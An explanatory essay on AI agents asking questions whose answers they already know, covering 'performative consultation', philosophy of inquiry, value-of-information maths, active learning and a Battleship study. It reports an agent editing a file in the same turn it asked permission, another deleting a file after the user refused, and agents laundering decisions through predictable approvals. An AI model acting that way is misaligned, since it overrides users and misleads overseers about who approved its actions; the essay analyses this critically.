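# When AI agents ask questions whose answers they already know

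## What it means to ask a question one can already answer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Most agents today run on a language model connected to other software, so that the model's output can edit files, fill in web forms or send messages. An agent seldom has everything it needs at the start, so it consults other people or programs. It can ask its user, the person who set the task, a clarifying question about what they want. It can make a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a search engine, a calculator or a test suite. It can also turn to an overseer, a person or system with authority to approve, correct or stop what it does.

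One party can fill two of these roles. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to approve commands one by one, so they oversaw the work they had ordered. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check took over this approval by default on several of the company's plans in August 2026, letting safe commands through and blocking risky ones.

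The usual argument for asking first is that a premature or mistaken tool action can do irreversible damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes this argument and adds that language models learn mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when to ask one. Unsurprisingly, then, agents sometimes ask questions they can already answer. Such a question may take only a few seconds of the user's time. It may also make a decision the agent has already made look like the user's, which is much worse.

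### Three senses of "knowing"

Saying that an agent "knows" an answer can mean that the answer is in the text it was given, that the answer follows from that text, or that the agent can almost certainly predict the reply.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether language models can pick the right question to ask, defines the first two senses precisely. It describes a problem as a set of variables, constraints that link them, values already assigned to some of them, and a target variable to solve for. A variable is known if it has an assigned value or if its value follows from the assignments and constraints. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many are left. If *x*₀ is the number of eggs at the start, *x*₁ the number eaten and *y* the number left, the constraint is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, and the text gives *x*₁ = 1. "How many eggs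 did Janet eat?" is therefore a known-answer question. The only question worth asking is how many eggs she had at the start. Once that is answered, *y* is also known, although nobody has stated it.

Some tests of agents use a narrower standard. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks to see whether agents ask for them, and flags as unnecessary any question about information already in the task prompt. This standard could miss a question whose answer takes two steps of inference.

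Prediction is different because it concerns what someone will say, which may not be true. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the agent's plans. An agent can therefore predict the reply to a routine permission request with some confidence, but not the reply to a plan. If many users approve requests by reflex, as Anthropic suspects, the agent can expect a "yes" whether or not the command is safe.

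In a borderline case, the agent doesn't have the answer yet but could easily get it. *For agents, there really are dumb questions*, a blog post from Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, gives examples: what the build command is, where some piece of code lives, which version the project is on. Anyone with access to the project's files can look these up, which takes less effort than asking and can be safer. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites for simulated users. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The site held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. A run on the original instructions, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded.

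### Whether a different answer would change anything

Whether an agent knows the answer to a question is separate from whether a different answer would change what it does, and most confusion about needless questions comes from treating them as the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring both whether agents ask and whether they ask when it matters for the action they would take.

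Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the agent assigns to receiving answer *a*, and let *d*(*a*) be what it does after receiving *a*. The agent knows the answer, in the predictive sense, if *p*(*a*) is close to 1 for one answer. Its action does not depend on the answer if *d*(*a*) is the same for every answer it could get. The first condition concerns the agent's forecast and the second its policy, and all four combinations of meeting or failing them occur.

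| | A different answer would change the action | No answer would change the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer not known** | An agent moving customer records asks which of two databases should receive them. The task names neither. | An agent asks which colours the user would like in a chart, then applies the company's house style whatever the reply. |
| **Answer known, or nearly** | A voice agent reads back a booking code that the caller has just spelled out, and corrects it if the caller objects. | An agent asks whether to write a script in Python, as the task specifies. It has already written the script and will hand it in regardless. |

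The read-back belongs in this cell because a confident forecast can be wrong. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, instructs its graders not to mark such read-backs as a fault even when the transcript shows a perfect match. Speech recognition can turn two different sounds into the same text, so the caller may notice a mismatch that the transcript doesn't show. The value of a small chance of correction, which decision theorists call the value of information, depends on the stakes. A request for consent can belong in the same cell, since the asker expects a "yes" but would stop at a "no".

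Counts of questions with known answers combine the two cells of the bottom row. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues sorted the 609 questions that nine models asked. 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% concerned one the user had left out, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some of the questions in the 53% were ones the simulated user had requested. On tasks that change something on a website, the agents asked questions in 78% of the runs where the user had wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm, and in only 16% of the runs where the user had told them to act.

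### When a question launders a decision

The full failure needs three conditions at once:

1. The answer is predetermined. The agent has it, can derive it, or can predict it almost with certainty.
2. The action does not depend on the answer.
3. Somebody counts the exchange as consultation. That may be the user, a manager reading the log, or a rule that requires approval before certain actions.

A question that meets only the first condition is wasteful. *Asking What Matters*, a 2026 study of coding agents that question a simulated user before starting work, warns that excess questions can use up the user's effort without improving the result. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults that make the model "more annoying and less useful". A question that is merely redundant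 warrants about that level of concern.

The second and third conditions together make a performative consultation, an exchange presented as seeking input although no answer could change what the agent does. This is already misleading, but it carries a risk for the agent, because if the user says "no" and the agent goes ahead, the log records an agent overriding its user. The first condition removes that risk. When the "yes" is certain beforehand, the log records a question, an approval and a matching action, and no reader can tell it from the log of a real consultation. When all three conditions hold, the agent has laundered its decision, which now appears to be someone else's, or at least to have been checked by someone else.

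The third condition matters because people check a system's work less carefully once it has asked them something. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) spent less time reviewing a response when clarifying questions had come before it, and were more willing to use it unchanged. Without the third condition, most of the harm disappears. An agent that reports "I had already deleted the files when I asked" has asked a needless question, but it has not made the deletion look as if someone approved it.

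An agent can meet these conditions without conscious intent, because they concern only what it would do if it got a different answer and how other people treat the exchange. Training could produce the pattern without any plan, for instance if a model learned to write a polite request before every deletion and separately learned to finish its tasks.

### One question about configuration files

Suppose a user wants a coding agent to merge a software project's settings from several configuration files into one new file. The agent merges them and then asks, "The old configuration files are no longer needed, so shall I delete them?"

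An agent that says nothing reads the old files any more and asks whether it can delete them is both making a claim about the software and requesting permission. It may be sure of the claim, having searched the code for every reference to the files, and still not know whether the user might want to keep them for comparison. If the original task said to remove the old files, the agent already has permission. A user who answers "yes" agrees to both the claim and the deletion, but may not have checked either. If a backup script on another machine turns out to need the files, the log will contain the user's agreement that they were no longer needed.

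The agent could word the question more fairly. It might write that it found no reference to the old files in the project, that it cannot see the deployment server, and that it can either keep the files or delete them. The user then knows what the agent checked and what it didn't, and can choose either option with equal ease. The reply is harder to predict, and if the agent will follow it, this is an ordinary clarifying question.

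Timing matters as much. A "no" before the deletion can save the files, but a "no" afterwards helps only if the agent is able and willing to restore them. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, an undated post on a Google developer forum, a user describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Antigravity code editor. It wrote "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal, so the user's answer could not prevent the edit. In its visible reasoning, the agent wrote that it was awaiting confirmation. It later explained that it had bundled the proposal and the edit into one message. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but nothing in the post has to be explained by a plan to deceive.

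The agent's response to "no" is the most telling of the three. If it leaves the files alone, the question was real, however predictable the reply. But it may instead ask again in other words until it gets a "yes", or carry out the action another way. Rakly3 (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor, reported rejecting an agent's request to delete a file, after which the agent removed the file from the command line anyway. Like the Antigravity post, this is a single complaint on a support forum, and neither shows how often such things happen. Rakly3 discovered the agent's behavior only by refusing. If Rakly3 had pressed "accept", an agent with the same disposition would have left a normal record of an approved deletion.

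The same question about the configuration files can fall in any cell of the table. It is a clarifying question if the agent asks it neutrally, before deleting anything, and will respect the reply. If the task already said to remove the files and the agent would still keep them on a "no", it is a check, perhaps a superfluous one. If the user's view is open but the agent will delete the files regardless, the question is idle, and a refusal will reveal this. All three conditions hold if the agent words the question to favour a "yes", puts it to a user who approves everything, deletes the files in the same turn and notes in its summary that the user approved.

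### How an answer gets fixed in advance

The facts sometimes determine the answer to a question. If a task specifies Python, for example, the truthful answer to "which language?" is Python, no matter who answers or how the agent phrases the question. That answer gives the agent no new information, though it is at least correct.

A question's wording can also determine the answer, which may then be wrong. Trial lawyers have long argued about this because US courts generally bar them from asking their own witnesses leading questions. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, reviewed the case law in 2021 and found that in most jurisdictions a yes-or-no question is leading only if it suggests which answer the questioner wants. By that test, "Shall I delete the old configuration files?" is acceptable, but first saying that the files "are no longer needed" makes the question leading.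 Indiana's courts use a stricter rule, under which a yes-or-no question is leading if it contains a material fact and the reply would settle the matter. The agent's question with that claim would probably be leading there too, because whether anyone needs the files is a material fact.

A single word can bias a question towards one answer. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* compares two ways doctors ask patients about further concerns. "Is there something else you'd like to discuss?" is biased towards "yes", but replacing "something" with "anything" biases it towards "no". The wording matters because patients bring three concerns to an appointment on average, while the usual opening question often draws out just one.

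AI systems do not have to ask leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer of the same name, describes three ways a question can steer: by introducing new content, by building in a presupposition, or by implicitly judging an answer. In an automated audit of interviews with 70 professionals, half conducted by SparkMe and half by an earlier system called MimiTalk, only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's received the worst score. Human experts who read 20 of the transcripts were slightly more critical, and remarked that SparkMe sometimes framed its questions heavily. The low count is only mildly reassuring about requests for approval, because a coding agent trying to finish its task needs a particular reply to complete an action it has started, while an interviewer does not.

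Rewording the question can separate these two cases. If a neutral version gets the same reply, the facts probably determined it; if the reply changes, the wording did. The test does not catch an agent that steers the answer by choosing whom to ask. Our coding agent could ask a neutral question about the configuration files to the colleague who complained about them last week, and never mention them to the person who runs the deployment server.

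## Good reasons to ask what one already knows

It isn't always wrong to ask a question whose answer one already knows. Teachers do it to test students, surgeons do it to confirm details before operating, and people ask to borrow a friend's car even when they know the friend will agree. Some philosophers nevertheless defend an "ignorance norm", at least for ordinary questions, which says that one should ask only if one doesn't know the answer. If this norm held without exception, already knowing the answer would make a question improper, whatever the asker did with the reply.

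### The case for the ignorance norm

The philosopher John Searle's 1969 account of questions allows for asking what one already knows. As Nielsen (2020) explains in *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts*, Searle treated questions as a kind of request. A real question requests information the speaker lacks, while an exam question requests information the speaker has. Nielsen adds a second condition, whether the speaker expects a reply, which separates exam questions from rhetorical ones. These conditions would group a performative consultation with exam questions, since the agent knows the answer and wants a reply anyway, but they don't cover what the speaker will do with the reply.

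Whitcomb (2017), in *One Kind of Asking*, argues for the norm in detail. The argument has four premises:

1. One kind of asking, which Whitcomb calls inquiring, makes people inquisitive if they tend to do it. Teachers can write exam after exam without being inquisitive, so exam questions are not inquiries and the norm does not cover them.
2. Rules partly define speech acts, as they define the moves in a game. One should promise only what one intends to do, for example. People can break such a rule and still be promising.
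3. Listeners assume by default that speakers follow these rules. People who inquire therefore present themselves as following the rule for inquiring.
4. The rule that best explains how people react to questions is "inquire only if you do not know the answer".

Most of the argument concerns the fourth premise. "It's snowing, but is it snowing?" sounds incoherent. If you ask people whether red is a colour, they suspect a joke. Questions can also deceive. A professor who has studied psychometrics for years can get out of serving on a committee by asking the dean what psychometrics is. The ignorance norm explains all three cases, because someone who inquires in effect claims not to know. A stricter rule, that one should inquire only if one has no belief about the answer, fits less well, because "I believe it froze last night, but did it?" is a good question to ask someone who knows.

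On this view, asking what one knows is wrong because it misleads, and the natural complaint is "But you knew the answer all along!" Whitcomb presents the case as plausible but not conclusive. Even if it succeeds, the ignorance norm does not rule out some consultations that are only for show. An agent that asks which colours a user would like, and then applies the company's house style regardless, obeys the norm because it does not know the answer when it asks, but it still misleads the user about whether its decision was open.

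*Inquiry and Belief* (Friedman, 2019) defends a related rule about the mind, that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. For Friedman, inquiring requires not only the right actions but also an attitude such as curiosity, in which the question is still open. In the main example, the fictional detective Inspector Morse has shot a doctor and must investigate the murder the next morning. He goes to the scene, asks questions and takes notes as he would in any other case, but he isn't trying to find out who did it. In another version, an enemy has planted false memories, so Morse wrongly believes he is the killer, and it seems just as odd to call him curious about who did it.

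### Checking what one already believes

Double-checking is the obvious difficulty for both rules. *Seeking Confirmation* (Millson, 2020) gives the example of someone who thinks mushrooms are a good source of vitamin D2 and asks their partner, a dietitian, to confirm it. This looks like inquiring into something one believes, and the grammar of such requests supports that reading. If someone says "Jim smokes, doesn't he?", the listener can reply "That's not true", just as if the speaker had asserted that Jim smokes. The speaker seems to express a belief and ask about it at the same time. Millson leaves this as a puzzle between two plausible rules. One possible solution is that people who seek confirmation are highly confident but don't quite believe, though this makes it harder to explain why their questions are so similar to assertions.

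In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard goes further and argues that one can know something and still properly double-check it. A student solves an equation, gets *x* = 15, and puts 15 back into the equation to check. Biologists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies look again with an electron microscope, which works on different physical principles. The student and the biologists already knew the answer, but checking gives them confidence or protects them against particular mistakes. Woodard also reports that Arianna Falbo, another philosopher, rejects the idea that every inquirer must treat the question as unsettled, since one can inquire just to confirm that something is so.

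Defenders of the rules have replies. Whitcomb considers a man who will default on his mortgage unless he gets to the bank today, and who asks whether it is open although he knows it is. Whitcomb answers that people are lenient with him because of his situation, but that he does misrepresent what he knows. Friedman allows double-checking as long as the checker drops the belief before reopening the question. Defenders can also redescribe the cases so that the student is really asking "do I know that *x* = 15?", which may still be open.

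Woodard has the stronger argument here, mainly because of another exam example. One student finishes early and checks her work, while a less prepared classmate has no time to. If checking meant giving up the belief, the careful student would know less than her classmate while she checked, which is hard to accept. The redescription also confuses her reason for checking with what she is checking, the value of *x*.

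Friedman and Woodard disagree about whether someone checking an answer still knows it, but the disagreement matters little for an agent about to delete files. Both allow the agent to check, and both expect a genuine checker to be open to finding a mistake.

### What an answer can do besides inform

Woodard discusses the philosopher Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows that she must remove a patient's left kidney and checks the notes again before operating. Brown holds that the surgeon has to check even though she knows. This duty may come from her job rather than from any rule about knowledge, but she should check either way. She will almost always learn nothing new, but in rare cases she will have misremembered, and she has to find out before removing the kidney because she cannot undo that. The value of checking depends on how likely she is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake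 would do.

A check is more useful when it could catch an error that the original method would repeat, as with the two microscopes. An agent checks very little by rereading its own summary of some configuration files, and would do better to search the files again. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people ought to double-check whenever they get evidence that their thinking may have gone wrong. An agent that has just misread one file name has such evidence about its reading of the others. The surgeon's check is a pretence if the surgeon looks at the notes after removing the kidney, or would dismiss the word "right" as a typing error. Empty checks can also be harmless, as with the people Friedman mentions in *Checking Again* who jiggle a lock a few extra times out of habit.

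Teachers ask questions they can already answer because the replies tell them about the student. The question may also get the student to think, which is the main purpose of what Nielsen calls therapeutic questions, where the speaker may not need a reply at all. Exam questions mislead nobody, because both sides know they are a test, but an exam becomes a pretence if every answer gets the same mark. A user may not realise that an agent is quizzing them, so the agent should tell them.

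An agent can test a source in much the same way, by asking it something the agent has already verified. Suppose an agent has a new database and thinks it equally likely to be good or useless. A good database gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, and a useless one gets 50% right by chance. After one correct answer, the probability that the database is good is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. After a wrong answer, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. The agent learns nothing about the subject of its question but quite a lot about the database, especially if the answer is wrong. It would learn nothing about the database from a question that any database would get right. The test is also pointless if the agent will use the database whatever the result.

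A less familiar reason to ask is to make something common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each member of a team has read that the old server shuts down on Friday, but none can be sure that the others have. If the manager asks "We all know it's Friday?" and everyone says yes, they can coordinate their plans. The manager's question creates common knowledge, whereas a rhetorical question, as Nielsen describes it, relies on common knowledge that already exists.

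*On asking* (Flamini, 2026) discusses a less friendly example from a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson. Sarah knows that an obstructive colleague has not read the minutes of last week's meeting. To expose him, she asks in front of everyone what he thought of a suggestion made there. Of the people surveyed, 62% judged that there was a question in this case and 29% that there was not. Only 38% saw a question when Sarah muttered "how are you" to the same colleague without caring about the answer. Most respondents, then, don't think a question has to ask for something the asker doesn't know.

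According to Flamini, a real question tries to get the other person to answer, and a sincere one does so to settle something the asker is wondering about or to start an audience wondering. By this standard, a performative consultation is a real question, because the agent needs the "yes", but hardly a sincere one, because the agent wants its audience to stop wondering. The manager's question about the server would be no better if someone replied, "I thought it was Monday, and my data is still on there", but the shutdown still went ahead on Friday with a note that the team had agreed.

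### Why a predicted yes is not consent

Permission is the hardest of these cases, because the asker may be right to feel certain. Suppose a friend has lent you her car a dozen times, the keys are on the hook, and you are sure she would lend it to you again. You still have to ask her, even if you are right about what she would say.

Suppose you want to take someone's car and can predict that she would say yes if you asked. You don't yet know that you may take it, because you may not until she agrees. Her "yes" gives you permission, in the way that a signature puts a contract into force. Asking her therefore doesn't break the ignorance norm, the norm against asking questions whose answers you already know.

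Correctly predicting that a car's owner would lend it does not replace her permission. If it did, anyone who could predict her well would have authority over the car, and a system that could predict her perfectly would never need to ask her anything. Similarly, a district still has to vote even if a pollster is certain of the result. Asking also gives the owner options that a prediction does not. She can lend the car on the condition that it's back by six, refuse for no reason, or lend it and make other plans for the evening.

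The obvious objection is that people don't always ask for permission they know they would get. They take a pen from a colleague's desk without asking, and a colleague who asked every time would be tiresome. Agents that ask about everything may even make consent less meaningful. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, possibly often by reflex, without really deciding.

Much of this is right, but in many of the everyday examples someone has already consented. A host who puts out biscuits has offered them, and a user who tells an agent to change whatever it likes in one folder has answered many small questions at once. Both have given real consent, in advance and in general terms. Such consent is also the best remedy for too many prompts, provided the user can narrow or withdraw it.

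In the remaining case, the pen, nobody has said anything. Predicting that the owner won't mind is a good enough reason to take it, because the loss is tiny and the owner can get the pen back by asking. But a prediction isn't consent. If the owner does mind, the person who took the pen can apologize for assuming otherwise, but can't truthfully say the owner agreed. Likewise, an agent that fixes a typo on the same assumption should report that it didn't ask first. This reasoning doesn't apply to the car or to files with no backup, because the owner may find out too late to object.

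Asking to borrow a friend's car is a pretence if you are already driving it or would take it whatever she said. Not asking would be more honest, because she would at least know that nobody had consulted her.

### Being ready for the other answer

In all these cases, the asker must be ready to act differently on some unexpected answer, even if that answer is very unlikely. The surgeon would stop on reading "right" in the notes, and the borrower would take the bus if the friend said no.

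Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, proposes a similar rule for inquiry, that one may not inquire into a question if it is rational to be sure that doing so won't improve what one knows or understands about it. The rule works well for curiosity but is too weak for consultation. It allows the agent to ask about chart colours, because the agent learns which colours the user likes, even though the chart comes out the same.

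Readiness is also different from having an open mind. Woodard describes a woman who is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the order confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend. Woodard does not count this as genuine double-checking, because the woman considers the matter closed. But if the confirmation showed the wrong day, she would presumably change the tickets, which is all her friend needs.

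The asker has to be both willing and able to act differently, so it must ask while the other course is still possible. The answer also has to affect the decision the agent asked about. When the Cursor agent was refused permission to delete a file, it deleted the file from the command line instead. It changed only its method, although the question was whether to delete the file at all.

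## How much a question is worth

An asker who would act on an unexpected answer still has to decide whether the question justifies the interruption. Two standard measures of a question's worth are expected information gain, which is how much the answer will reduce the asker's uncertainty on average, and value of information, which is how much better the asker can act on average with the answer than without it. The two can differ sharply, because an answer that removes a lot of uncertainty may not help the asker act, while it may be very useful to confirm something the asker is already almost sure of.

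### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Expected information gain builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If an agent gives each possible state of affairs *s* the probability *p*(*s*), the entropy of its beliefs is

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

Bits measure uncertainty. An agent has one bit of uncertainty if it thinks two possibilities are equally likely, three bits if it thinks eight are equally likely, and none if it is certain.

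A question's expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, where each answer *a* counts in proportion to its probability:

EIG = *H*(*S*) − Σ *p*(*a*) *H*(*S* | *a*)

Suppose a coding agent thinks there is a 0.95 chance that the user wants it to delete some old configuration files. An honest answer would remove the agent's uncertainty, so the information gained by asking equals the entropy beforehand: 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or 0.286 bits. The same question would provide 1 bit if the agent had no idea what the user wanted, and about 0.011 bits if the probability were 0.999.

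If the answer already follows from the task description, the information gain is zero. But the gain depends on what the agent is uncertain about. In the earlier example, where the agent tests a database with a question whose answer it has already verified, the agent learns nothing new about the question's subject but gains about 0.2 bits of information on whether the database is any good.

### Measuring what the answer is good for

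Bits take no account of consequences. To include them, let *U*(*d*) be the payoff from action *d*, which depends on what the user really wants. The value of information (VoI) is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now:

VoI = Σ *p*(*a*) max *E*[*U*(*d*) | *a*] − max *E*[*U*(*d*)]

Each "max" picks the best available action *d*, and *E* is the average over what the agent still doesn't know. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule for language-model agents. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each candidate question's value, asks the question with the highest positive result, and acts if no result is positive.

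In this example, deleting the files is worth 10 if the user wants it, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The table compares a case where an unwanted deletion is worth −100, perhaps because there is no backup, with one where it is worth −10. Each question subtracts 1.

| | Unwanted deletion costs 100 | Unwanted deletion costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 |
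| Ask, then follow the answer (before the cost of asking) | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Value of the information | 5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from asking | 4 | −0.5 |
| Ask, then delete whatever the answer | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

The question carries 0.286 bits in both columns but is worth asking only in the first. With these numbers, asking breaks even when the harm from an unwanted deletion is 20. An almost certain answer can still be valuable if a mistake would do enough harm, which is why the surgeon rereads the notes. If the chance of a "yes" were 0.999 and the harm from a mistake were 5,000, the question would again be worth 5, despite carrying only 0.011 bits.

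The example assumes that the user answers truthfully. If a user who doesn't want the deletion would still approve it by reflex 80% of the time, the question prevents only a fifth of the mistakes. Its value in the first column then falls from 5 to 1, just enough to offset the burden of asking.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule in a guessing game with two sets of stakes. The agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal from 100 possibilities and 10 points for diagnosing a disease from 15. In a comparison that deducted 0.05 points per question, the agent kept asking questions in the medical game for several rounds after a rival that used a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold seems wrong because it treats a 90% guess the same whether it is about an animal or a disease.

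### When no answer would change the action

The last row of the table describes an agent that asks and then deletes the files whatever the answer. It loses 1 in both cases for asking the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result, which goes back to work on decision theory in the 1960s. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that picks the best action, since the agent could always ignore it, but it is worth nothing to an agent whose action doesn't depend on the answer.

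This is because an agent's possible beliefs after an answer must average out to its belief beforehand. In the first column, deletion has a payoff of 10 after a "yes" and −100 after a "no", but its average payoff is still 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The answer can raise that average only if the agent does something other than delete after a "no".

A performative consultation therefore has a value of information of zero, however many bits the answer carries. If an agent asks its user to choose among eight equally likely chart colours, the answer supplies three bits, but they are useless if the agent will apply the house style anyway. People sometimes want information they can't use, but the agent's user hasn't asked for any. A question with zero value isn't necessarily performative, because the agent may have honestly misjudged how useful the answer would be.

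The proof assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows, not the available actions or their payoffs. Requests for permission break this assumption, because a "yes" also changes what the agent may do. An agent that needs consent must therefore still ask for it, even when the question's calculated value is zero.

The value of a question also depends on whose payoffs go into the formula. Suppose training rewards an agent for finishing its task and does not penalize it for an unwanted deletion. The question about the files is then worth 5 to the user and nothing to the agent. If training also gives a small reward for consulting the user, the agent has an incentive to launder its decision by asking the question and then deleting the files whatever the user answers.

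### What happens when an agent pursues certainty

Many systems choose questions by information gain alone, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies this method to agents' clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the method is a special case of the value calculation. If the only benefit is certainty about what the user wants, and asking carries no penalty, a question's value equals its expected information gain.

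When a request is ambiguous, an assistant called REVOIR uses a language model to propose several readings and score how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts candidate questions and simulates how a user with each intention would reply. REVOIR asks the best question only if it expects the answer to improve its final response enough to justify the extra exchange. Otherwise, it responds immediately. A second version works in much the same way but aims to reduce uncertainty, so comparing the two shows what difference it makes to consider a question's effect on the response.

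With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The version that asked questions to increase certainty used up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. REVOIR scored only slightly higher but asked considerably fewer questions, as one would expect if the extra questions settled details that didn't affect the response.

The gap widened when simulated users could correct a bad response. REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the other version used 6.9 to reach its best score, which was only slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57). When a mistake is easy to correct afterwards, such as a misunderstood history question, there is much less need to ask beforehand. This doesn't apply to mistakes such as deleting files that have no backup.

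In a second test, REVOIR planned household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions.

### Never asking for what one can deduce

Researchers in active learning worked on a version of this problem decades before language-model agents existed. In active learning, a program that is learning to sort examples into categories chooses which examples a person should label. Labeling takes a person's time, so the program shouldn't request a label it could work out for itself. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) proposed an algorithm that follows this principle exactly.

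Suppose a user wants to archive every file older than some cutoff but can't say what the cutoff is. The user can only look at a file and answer "archive" or "keep". Once the user has said "keep" for a file 400 days old and "archive" for one 600 days old, the cutoff must lie between 400 and 600 days. Only files in that range are still in doubt. Asking about a file 700 days old would be pointless, because it is older than any cutoff still possible.

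The rules that fit all the answers so far form the version space, *V*. The disagreement region is the set of examples on which at least two of those rules differ. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, writes it as

DIS(*V*) = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for some *h*, *g* in *V*}

The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner algorithm, or CAL, then works as follows:

1. Start with every rule that might be correct.
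2. Take the next unlabelled example.
3. If any two remaining rules disagree about it, ask for the label and discard the rules that got it wrong.
4. If all the remaining rules agree, move on without asking.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget for labels or the supply of examples runs out, then use any remaining rule.

Skipping examples in step 4 loses no information. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) explains that the correct rule is always among those remaining. If the remaining rules all agree on an example's label, that label must be correct, so asking for it would not eliminate any of them.

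Now suppose there are 1,023 files of different ages, so the cutoff could fall in 1,024 places. Asking about every file takes 1,023 questions. If the files come up in random order and every cutoff is equally likely, CAL asks about 13 of them on average. Binary search needs exactly 10, because it always picks the middle file of those still in doubt and gains a full bit from every answer. CAL has to take files as they come, and it skips one only if every remaining cutoff gives the same answer for it. It will therefore ask about a file even when all but one of the remaining cutoffs give the same answer, though such a question provides very little information on average.

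Choosing which questions to ask saves more examples when the required precision is higher. Cohn and colleagues note that a learner needs on the order of (1/*ε*) ln(1/*ε*) randomly chosen examples to locate a boundary on a line to within an error *ε*, but only on the order of ln(1/*ε*) if it can choose where to ask. Cutting the error to a tenth takes more than ten times as many random examples, but only three or four extra questions with binary search. According to *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024), CAL achieves an exponential saving only on problems where the disagreement coefficient, which tracks how fast the disagreement region shrinks, is finite.

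Cohn and colleagues also point out that random questions become less useful as learning proceeds. A random example teaches the learner something only if it falls in the disagreement region, which keeps shrinking. By the same logic, an agent that consults its user on a fixed schedule will increasingly ask questions it could answer itself.

CAL's guarantee depends on correct labels. If the user says "keep" for a file that should go, the algorithm discards the correct cutoff and never asks about it again. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes ways to extend CAL to unreliable labels, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adapts it to neural networks in an algorithm called NeuralCAL.

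A learner must also know which rules are still possible, and its own confidence is a poor guide to this. Cohn and colleagues describe a simple method that asks only where a single neural network's output is neither clearly "yes" nor clearly "no". They tried it on a concept made up of two separate regions, one of which the initial random examples had missed. The network's output in the missed region was a clear "no", so ten rounds of questions refined only the other region. Other networks that fitted the data equally well would have given different outputs, but the method didn't compare networks. An agent that asks only when it is unsure could likewise fail to ask where it is confident but wrong.

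### Wasted questions in Battleship

Board games let researchers count worthless questions exactly, or nearly so. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts Battleship for two players on the same side. A Captain has up to 40 shots to sink four ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares, and may also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A Spotter, who can see the ships, answers them.

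The researchers recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs and took turns in each role. Then three language models played Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as Spotter. Each model played 54 games with each strategy. To measure a question's information gain, the researchers had a language model translate the question into a short program and ran the program on many possible arrangements of the ships. The share of arrangements for which the program returned "yes" is the probability *p* of that answer.

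Spotters make mistakes. The human ones answered correctly 92.5% of the time. If a Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, the expected information gain becomes

EIG = *H*(*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*) − *H*(*ε*)

where *H* of a single probability is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with that probability. The first term is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will say, and the second is the part that comes only from the Spotter's mistakes. Grand and colleagues set *ε* to 0.1 for the models' games, so the best possible question, with *p* = 0.5, carries 0.531 bits. A question whose true answer is certain carries none.

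The formula also measures the value of double-checking. After one "yes" to an evenly balanced question, the Captain should be 90% sure. Asking the same question again is still worth about 0.21 bits, provided the Spotter wouldn't just repeat the same mistake.

The table gives the main results. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the ships with few misses. In the rows marked "best of several", the model drafted up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected gain.

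| Captain | Average gain per question (bits) | Questions with zero gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
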